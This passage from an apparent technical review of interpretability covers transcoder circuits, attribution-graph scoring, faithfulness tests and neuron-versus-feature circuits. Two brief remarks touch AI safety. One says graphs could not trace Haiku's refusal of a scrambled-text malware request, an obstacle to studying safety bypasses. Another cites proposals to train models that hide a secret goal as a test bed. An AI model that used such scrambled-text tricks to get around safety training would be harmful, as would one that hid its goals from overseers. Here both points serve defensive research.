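One of the two studies without this extra rule began with example 5701, where the chosen feature was strongly active at token 37. Two first-layer features contributed heavily at that token, and the de-embeddings of both were variants of the semicolon. Token 36 had a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967, and token 31 had one for an opening bracket. A middle-layer feature contributed from token 35. Its strongest fixed connections were to first-layer features for surnames, with "kowski" and "chenko" at the top of one de-embedding and "Burnett" and "Hawkins" in another. Together, the opening bracket, surname, year and semicolon suggested an academic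 citation. A second example showed a similar pattern, along with a feature for words such as "Accessed" and "Springer".

From the circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature marks semicolons in citations, and the texts confirmed it. Example 5701, for instance, contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". However, they had probably misidentified one token. They took token 35 for part of the surname, but other features in the circuit place the "P" and the "ck" of "Poeck" at tokens 32 and 34, so token 35 must be the comma after it. They noticed that their analysis had found no feature for commas, though many of the citations contained them. To see whether the comma mattered, they tested "(Leisman, 1976;" and "(Leisman 1976;". The feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it. When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, both values fell to 4.9, so the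 transcoders reproduced less than half of the feature's response.

The researchers graded five of their nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successes and two as failures. One success was a prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable but would occasionally respond to Cyrillic text. One failure was a guess that a feature represents biology as a subject of study. The feature also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics.

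A partly successful guess about a feature shows more clearly what transcoders miss. Dunefsky and colleagues expected the feature to respond to "caught" and its synonyms, but it responded only to forms of "caught", and almost only to the participle. In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". Replacing the earlier MLPs with transcoders changed these values to 16.5 and 9.0, which removed most of the difference.

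The blind studies covered only nine features, and the people who made the guesses also marked them. The studies also had no control, such as guessing from de-embeddings without a circuit, which might have been enough for the feature that simply responds to the word "All". But a blind study can show that a guess is wrong, and two of these did. Researchers who trace a circuit for a behaviour they already know about have no comparable protection against seeing what they expect.

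### How attribution graphs are scored

Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness as an average over a set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues build a separate graph for each prompt, and their scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes.

Both scores use the influence matrix from the pruning step, B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where A holds each node's input shares and each entry of B sums the strengths of all paths between two nodes. The closed form is valid because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A gives I. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards, so every power of A higher than the length of the longest path in the graph is zero.

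Consider an invented graph with one feature. The output takes 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature takes 0.5 of its input from a token and 0.5 from another error node. Three paths lead to the output from nodes that have no inputs of their own:

- token → feature → output: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- error → feature → output: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- error → output: 0.2

The strengths add up to 1 because all influence starts at either a token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that starts at tokens, here 0.4. It is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its share, ends at a token.

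The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that does not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the example, the output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, and the feature has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.5, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67.

Graph completeness has little to do with circuit completeness as Marks and colleagues define it. Graph completeness involves no ablation, and its ideal value is 1 rather than 0.

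The replacement score is stricter than graph completeness because errors accumulate along a path. In a chain where every node takes 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error, graph completeness is 0.8 at any length, while the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

Neither score can detect a feature that does the wrong thing, because the graph attributes to each feature whatever it writes on this prompt, and both scores count that contribution as explained.

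### How much cross-layer transcoders capture

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had an average normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%, with 88 features active on a typical token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. The CLT for the more capable model was therefore less accurate and less sparse, even though it had three times as many features.

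When the CLT replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly and gave it a probability below 80%. This excludes the easy predictions, which the CLT would probably match more often, and all the cases where the original model was wrong. The 50% is therefore useful for comparing CLTs with other replacements, which did worse, but not for estimating how often the model with the CLT would agree with the original on ordinary text.

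To compare types of transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues scored the unpruned graphs of 260 prompts. Moving from one transcoder per layer to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) improved the scores more than any other change, while adding features had large but diminishing returns. They give separate figures for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". In that comparison, both kinds of transcoder had 10 million features.

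| Replacement | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equal on completeness, so a typical node in either one receives about a fifth of its input from errors. The large gap in the replacement score probably comes from the number of steps. If 78% of the input at each step came from sources other than errors, a four-step chain would score 0.37, while a two-step chain with 80% at each step would score 0.64. Paths through a CLT are shorter, but this makes the explanation better only if the model itself doesn't take the steps that the CLT skips.

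A CLT also has many more parameters than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores, though the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. The results for Llama 3.2 1B were similar.

Some of their other experiments show that greater accuracy doesn't always raise the replacement score. They added a linear shortcut from the input to the output of each per-layer transcoder. On GPT-2 small this reduced the reconstruction error but did not raise the replacement score, perhaps because the shortcut also passes on errors from earlier layers. They also fine-tuned a set of these transcoders so that the complete replacement model would predict more like the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between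 the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can get better at imitating the original's output while its graphs attribute slightly more to errors. The choice between transcoders therefore depends on which of these matters more, and for reading circuits it's presumably the graphs.

An average score can also hide prompts where the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues studied Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspelt words. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The CLT's training data contained little text of this kind. This is a problem for using attribution graphs to study attempts to get around a model's safety training, since many such attempts rely on strange text. Lindsey and colleagues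 also report that many graphs contain too many error nodes to follow the important paths.

### What pruning costs

The scores above are for complete graphs, which are too large to read. To score a pruned graph, researchers treat the removed nodes as errors. Lindsey and colleagues describe a version that adds each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four thresholds. The graph was for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which uses an invented acronym. The threshold is roughly the share of influence on the output that the remaining nodes account for.

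| Threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first nodes lowers completeness only slightly. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, despite removing far fewer nodes. Across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues could generally remove 90% of nodes with a loss of about 20% in completeness.

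Researchers can get a small graph either by training a sparser transcoder or by pruning harder. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two works best. They recommend training transcoders with 5–10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

The hand-grouped diagrams in the published case studies are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score them, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as the features that identify a sum as a maths problem. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it means that the part of the analysis people read is not scored.

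### Behaviours studied on single prompts

Most published graphs belong to case studies, and one about sport is fairly typical. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% probability. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from the name and activates basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer and less effect on the other path, as expected if the two run in parallel.

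The labels in such diagrams call for some caution. Ameisen and colleagues included a feature in the Michael Jordan group that is more strongly active on the word "synergy". They point out that it plays the right role on this prompt, which is all the diagram is meant to show, but readers can infer little from the label about what the feature does elsewhere.

Features can also be so narrow that an explanation of one prompt doesn't apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A feature for saying "during" should be active on all twelve, but they found none that was. Features also seemed to become more specific as the CLT grew, so although larger CLTs leave less of the computation to error nodes, they may make it harder to find one circuit for a whole behaviour.

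Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as execution traces, which record what happened on one input, rather than as general algorithms. The public website Neuronpedia had produced over 7,000 of these graphs by about August 2025. Lindsey and colleagues mention work on well-known tasks, such as greater-than, state capitals and addition, and on ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file". This sentence could continue with "he was arrested", or with "was discarded", which makes the file the subject of a new clause. Transcoder circuits in Llama 3.2 1B contained features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence, and intervening on these features changed how the model continued. Researchers have also studied models that process images and, in *DifFRACT*, one that generates them.

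### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* comes closer to a test on a dataset. It tests whether language models choose a word in advance and then prepare for it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", the model needs some idea of the noun before producing it. The paper counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context that fits it (backward planning). Decoding the later word from the model's activations isn't enough, because the model may not be using that information.

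The study covers Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but "a" is also much more common than "an". The two smallest models never wrote "an". The largest wrote it in over 80% of the cases where it was correct, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

The researchers computed a graph for every example and read a sample of the graphs. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated others that promote "an". The researchers then automatically searched the whole dataset for such planning features. A feature qualified if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun directly or had that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts.

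Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an" and had almost no effect on "a". Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying its planning features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. So the smaller models seem to have a rudimentary form of the same mechanism, but far fewer planning features are active when they fail.

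A simpler explanation is that the direction representing "accountant" might happen to raise the score of "an" directly, without a chain of features. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting was as likely to hurt as to help. Intermediate features, such as those that promote an article, must therefore carry much of the effect. Few studies of transcoder circuits have tested an intermediate step in a path this way over a whole set of examples.

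The results were less clear on other tasks. A similar test with "is" and "are" worked, but one with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful. The researchers also had the models complete 985 rhyming couplets, because an earlier study had found that Haiku picks a rhyme in advance and builds the line towards it. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often picked a rhyme early, but they seldom built the rest of the line towards it.

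The interventions test the planning features, not the graphs as a whole. These features carry only a small part of the influence in the graphs, even when the model correctly predicts "an". The researchers think much of the rest comes from features that promote either article, "a" or "an". This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

### How the evidence compares with that for sparse feature circuits

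Marks and colleagues found each agreement circuit on one set of sentences and scored it on another. Researchers rarely test attribution graphs this way. The graph for "telephone" is scored on the prompt that produced it, and nobody would expect the same nodes to explain a different sentence. Ge and colleagues did score transcoder circuits on 20 Mary-and-John sentences, but they did so by adding up attributions, without running the model with everything outside the circuit removed.

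A replacement score of 0.61 also can't be compared directly with the faithfulness of 0.21 that Marks and colleagues report for the circuits they labelled, because the two scores treat errors in opposite ways. Marks and colleagues let error nodes count towards a circuit's performance, whereas any influence that begins at an error node lowers the replacement score. But they measure faithfulness by ablating the rest of the model, while the replacement score is calculated only by adding up paths in a graph.

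Transcoder circuits have other kinds of evidence. Researchers have traced them in much larger models, up to Haiku, and have run blind case studies, which the original work on sparse feature circuits did not include. The Qwen-3 study also tests the connections between features, whereas SHIFT, the method that removed gender bias from a classifier, would have given the same result even if all the connections had been wrong. However, SHIFT did produce a better classifier, whose accuracy anyone can check. Lindsey and colleagues list the lack of such practical tests for attribution graphs as an open problem. They propose training models to hide knowledge, from a single secret word to a complicated goal, and measuring how well each method helps researchers find it.

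## Whether transcoder circuits follow the model's own steps

A replacement model is mechanistically faithful to the extent that it works by the same steps as the original. A transcoder can match an MLP's output through a different computation, just as two programs can sort a list with different algorithms and return the same result. Its training loss doesn't penalise this. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and that the difference would only show on unfamiliar inputs.

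*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) traces the problem to the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE whose features are readable and add up to the right vector may be inconvenient for studying circuits, but it won't mislead anyone about the activations. A transcoder can produce the correct output and still mislead people about how the model computes it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens a replacement model to a model organism in biology and argues that comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always behave alike. This is a fair criticism of relying on reconstruction error. But researchers can often tell mechanisms apart by changing an intermediate value, because mechanisms that agree on ordinary inputs may respond differently to the change.

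### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effect of one feature on another. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph and no effect in the model, or the reverse. Influence ignores sign, so the test measures how strongly one feature affects another, but not whether the later feature is excited or suppressed.

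To ablate a cross-layer feature in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs once, in advance, and hold the MLPs at those values over a short range of layers. After that range the model runs freely. Subtracting the feature's contribution at every layer while the model runs could count its effect twice, because changing an earlier MLP's output may already change a later one's.

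Part of the agreement is almost guaranteed, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of feature A on feature B depends only on fixed weights. Suppressing A will therefore lower B almost regardless of how the original MLPs work. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether the change in B then affects feature C and then the output.

They also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same perturbation in it and in the original model, with attention frozen in both, and comparing the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so after one layer the replacement model seems to get the size of the change about right but its direction partly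 wrong.

The discrepancies compound over further layers. The direction gets gradually worse, while the size can be far off, perhaps because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the rescaling factors as the original model does. Larger CLTs were slightly worse on direction and worse on size, although they reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well as CLTs, and their error was smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster after several.

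These results are less encouraging than the published case studies, where interventions usually had the expected effect, but the case studies were an easier test. Ameisen and colleagues typically perturbed whole groups of features, tried several layers, and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", for example, inhibiting the feature that promotes an A in second place had a minor effect at a strength of −1 and a visible one at −5. Such experiments can confirm that one group of features promotes another, but they provide little evidence about the edge weights.

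### Shorter paths

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much CLTs shorten a graph by averaging the length of the paths from the input tokens to the output, weighted by influence. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark", the average path length was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

The per-layer graph contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in layer 1, which removes the repetition and makes the graph more robust. In the per-layer graph, if one layer's transcoder has no Copenhagen feature, the path breaks there and can't be traced further back.

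However, the per-layer graph also shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the model itself works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents its causal structure. Neither graph can show whether it does, but an intervention might. If the per-layer graph is right, suppressing the Denmark features halfway through the model should weaken later Copenhagen features, an effect the CLT graph does not predict.

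### A two-step circuit rewritten as one-step circuits

In a language model, nobody knows the true steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a tiny network in which they are known, because the researchers set the weights by hand. Its four inputs are each +1 for true or −1 for false, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first of the network's two MLP layers has four neurons:

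e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, then e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. So e + f is 1 when the first XOR is true, and g + h is 1 when the second is. The second layer has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only when both XORs are true. Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate the picture.

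The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs, acting as a lookup table. Four of them are each active for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and write that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four are active when an XOR is false. A graph built from this CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer and omit the step from the XORs to the answer. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second layer read only e, f, g and h, as the real network's second layer does.

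The difference matters when someone intervenes on the network. If e, f, g and h are set to 0 before the second layer reads them, the network computes ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input. The CLT's output doesn't change, because the features that produce it read only a, b, c and d.

The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. Some CLTs simply limit the number of active features, so an active feature can write to additional layers without counting again toward the limit. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The concatenated vector has a length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features with one vector each would have a total length of 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N and N. The penalty also applies a tanh, which levels off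 and so increases the single feature's advantage.

Some readers objected that a single MLP layer can compute this function, so a one-step account of it is not really wrong. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how this particular network computes the function, and this network uses two steps. Another reader suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1, where the CLT's outputs might differ from the network's, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers thought the test worthwhile but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The reader's argument is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but anyone who wants to monitor or edit an intermediate step needs to know that it exists.

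### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

A lookup table is small for 16 inputs but would be impossibly large for most of language, so CLTs for real models may have to keep more of the intermediate steps. The evidence that they skip some steps is indirect. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers of active features in every layer, which suggests that the imbalance comes from the CLT rather than from GPT-2.

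Attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B showed a similar contrast. With a CLT, nearly all of the direct contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily through the model. But the two kinds of transcoder came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. The MIT licence, a common software licence, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B has memorised the phrase and predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs, which suggests that general grammar supports the memorised answer. The CLT graph connects the output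 mainly to features in the first two layers, which looks like pure memorisation.

The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the present-tense features, but these features aren't specific to the licence. They were active in the expected places on 11 of 20 other texts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. This is good evidence that the model uses something like these features, but it doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. The researchers accept that per-layer transcoders might sometimes show steps that the model doesn't take.

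One reader thought the case showed only that this CLT had missed a feature. The researchers answered that the penalty makes CLTs systematically miss middle-layer features. They propose summing the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to N layers would count as N instead of √N in the penalty. Another reader had already tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Using the length of the joined vectors may therefore be only a minor cause, or the tanh may preserve most of the reduction in penalty for features that write to many layers.

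### A transcoder that memorises

Per-layer transcoders are less free to skip steps, since each one has to predict the output of its own layer from that layer's input. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same contents in memory after every step, which probably forces them to use the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still diverge from the model within a single layer, as Olah shows with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

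yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the basic setup, some inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1 and the rest are zero. A transcoder trained on such data finds almost exactly the two features per input that the formula suggests. Olah then made one data point, p, recur in 5% of the training data. Its first three inputs are 1 and all the others are 0. The transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

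p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. This feature recognises p and writes p. The ordinary features for the first three inputs had shifted so that they were inactive on p.

As an invented example, suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. This is correct and takes one active feature instead of three, so the sparsity penalty favours it. If the third input is lowered to 0.9, the real network lowers the third output to 0.9 and leaves the first two at 1. The feature's activation also falls to 0.9, but this lowers all three outputs to 0.9.

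Transcoder features that memorise repeated data need both repetition and pressure towards sparsity, and in Olah's experiments the product of the two determined whether they formed. Language models also memorise repeated texts, so such a feature can describe the model correctly. For a text as common as the MIT licence, it would be hard to tell from the transcoder alone whether the model or only the transcoder had memorised it.

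As a possible remedy, Olah proposes comparing Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that shows how much each output responds to a small change in each input. At p, each of the first three outputs of the real network responds only to its own input, so that block of the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the invented example, the transcoder has a one in all nine places. The training loss can penalise the difference:

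‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of computation, but multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same quantity on average. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three inputs were still slightly inaccurate.

A transcoder could spuriously match the model's Jacobian by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian but are hardly active. A perfect match may also be the wrong goal for a model with superposition. If one feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian also reflects whatever else those neurons help to represent, and a good transcoder should leave that out. Olah presents these points as preliminary and asks readers to have little confidence in them.

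*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how closely the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the MLPs they imitate. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3. Using only the features that closely copy a single neuron gave the same value, while using only the remaining features gave about 0.05. A perfect match would score 1, but sparsity itself probably accounts for much of the shortfall, because keeping only the MLP's most active neurons gave a similar or slightly better match in late layers. The measure covers only very small changes to the input, so it can't replace tests with larger interventions.

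The same work reports a preliminary result on two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Features that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. In per-layer transcoders, neuron-like features provided nearly all of the match with the MLP, so the connections across layers could be the least faithful part of a CLT. Nobody has yet measured that match directly for these CLTs.

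### Models trained to contain a known circuit

Hand-built networks show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in trained models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers that are closer to ordinary networks, each trained to follow a known circuit. Most of the circuits come from short programs, and one is a simplified version of the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

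Gupta and colleagues first assign each step of a program to an attention head or MLP layer in a network. They then replace the result of one step with its value on another input, in both the program and the network, and train the network to give the same answer as the program. An earlier version of this technique left the unassigned heads free to influence the output, so they also patch those heads and train the network to keep its output unchanged. The 16 models in their main evaluation met both training goals on all validation data. Most weights in networks compiled directly from programs are zero, and the weights of these 16 models look more like those of ordinarily trained networks.

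On these models, ACDC clearly outperformed an older method that had previously been hard to distinguish from it. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but it came close to ACDC when it used integrated gradients. But the known circuits consist of heads and whole MLP layers, so they can't be used to check whether a transcoder has divided an MLP into the right features. Gupta and colleagues think the models could in principle test feature methods too, but they left out SAEs because a network that does only one task has too few features to show superposition.

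In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested features more directly. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Each MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of decomposition that SAEs and transcoders are used to find. Most neurons in this model also have a recognisable meaning.

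They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, and compared the vector each neuron writes with the most similar vector each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with variants of the training method, which supports using transcoders rather than SAEs to study computation.

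But the transcoder's vectors were far from perfect, even though its reconstruction error was only 1%. The test also favored the transcoder, because Korznikov and colleagues gave it the exact number of features and of active features, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Some of the mismatch may come from rarely active neurons, which count fully in the average but contribute little to the error. Even so, a transcoder with almost no reconstruction error can still learn parts that differ noticeably from the model's own.

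### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained the language model itself to have simple circuits, so they didn't need a transcoder. They forced most weights to be exactly zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value.

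The circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating them severely damaged performance on the tasks. Gao and colleagues note that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that full confidence would require stricter tests.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needs only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Unlike an ordinary attribution graph, this circuit also explains why the head attends where it does.

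Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models' mistake is the most direct evidence that a finding from a weight-sparse model can apply to an ordinary one, though they might make it for a different reason. Gao and colleagues interpreted just three circuits by hand and chose tasks that looked simple.

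Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, so studying them cannot simply replace the study of ordinary models. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for the colon after "while True" had a weaker effect. A bridged sparse model is a kind of replacement model, so it would need the same perturbation tests as a transcoder, and these two edits only begin that testing.

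## Features compared with neurons as the units of a circuit

Much of the case for feature circuits rested on their small size. In the agreement tests of Marks and colleagues, a circuit of fewer than 100 features outperformed one of 1,500 neurons, and the gap was wider in the larger of their two models. In 2026 Arora and colleagues reran the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different definition of a neuron and a different way of estimating a neuron's importance, and found neuron circuits about as small as the feature circuits.

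The rest of the procedure was close to the original, with 300 sentence pairs used to find each circuit and 40 to test it. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions. As before, an SAE circuit could include an error node if the node's score was high enough.

### MLP activations and MLP outputs

Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of MLP outputs as neurons, while Arora and colleagues later used the MLP activations. Using activations gave circuits about a hundredth the size for similar scores, even though an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 output coordinates.

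They think this is because MLP activations form a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, so one neuron can be strongly active while another is inactive, and rotating the axes would change what the layer computes. The axes of an MLP output aren't special in this way, because later layers read the output through matrices. Rotating every vector in the residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match would change the coordinates but not the model's behavior. Training therefore puts little pressure on a concept to line up with a single output axis.

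Suppose a single neuron detects plural subjects. When it activates, it adds a vector with 4,096 entries, most of them nonzero, to the residual stream. A circuit of MLP activations needs one node to represent this, while a circuit of MLP outputs needs thousands, each with only a small effect.

The distribution of importance scores fits this explanation. The scores of MLP activations were more spread out than those of MLP outputs, with more extreme values, so a few top nodes accounted for more of the effect. The highest-scoring activations were also spread fairly evenly through the model, whereas the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers. Even a small circuit of MLP outputs would therefore have revealed little about how the model works out whether the subject is plural.

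### How RelP scores a neuron

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues eliminated this difference with relevance patching (RelP), which estimates importance from a modified gradient.

RelP first runs the model as usual. For the backward pass, it holds constant the attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and part of the nonlinear function in each MLP. Attribution graphs also hold the first two constant, but they replace the MLPs with transcoders, while RelP keeps the model's own neurons.

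The third constant depends on how Llama's neurons work. Each neuron computes two numbers from the layer's input x, a gate g = w_gate · x and a value u = w_up · x. Its activation is

h = SiLU(g) · u, with SiLU(g) = g · σ(g)

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP freezes σ(g) at its current value s, which turns SiLU into the straight line s · g. An ordinary gradient uses the tangent to the curve, while this line runs from the origin to the current point. They differ most where the curve is flat. At g = −1.28 the tangent is horizontal, so an ordinary gradient would find that the gate has no effect, but the frozen version has a slope of 0.22.

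The activation is now h = s · g · u, where g and u are both linear functions of x, and this product leads to double counting. Suppose g = 2, u = 5 and s = 0.88, so h = 8.8. Multiplying the gate by its gradient gives 2 × (0.88 × 5) = 8.8, and multiplying the value by its gradient gives 5 × (0.88 × 2) = 8.8, for a total of 17.6, twice the neuron's actual activation. The half rule divides both gradients by two, so each part contributes 4.4 and the total is 8.8. Without this rule, a contribution would double at each gated MLP it passed through and count eight times after three.

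The score of a neuron v is then

RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where x is now the original sentence, x′ is its counterpart with the other number, and m is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. A positive score means that the neuron's value on the original sentence favours the correct verb. One backward pass gives the scores of all neurons, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment. The frozen constants affect only the choice of nodes, because Arora and colleagues test the finished circuit on the unmodified model.

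They also prove that the half rule conserves the total contribution from one layer to the next when the scores compare each node with zero. With sentence pairs, the constants come from only one of the two sentences, so the scores may not add up exactly to the difference between the sentences.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons at every token, spread across 32 layers. RelP also improved circuits made of MLP outputs and of residual-stream coordinates. It slightly improved circuits made of SAE features on MLP outputs, but not those made of SAE features on the residual stream.

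On this task, feature circuits are therefore no longer smaller than neuron circuits, at least when the neurons are chosen with RelP and the SAEs are of this quality. Neuron circuits also have no error nodes, whereas small feature circuits in Pythia-70M scored well partly because of them. But the neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the test leaves the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons do not explain how information about the subject reaches the verb.

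### Unpaired sentences, other models and edges

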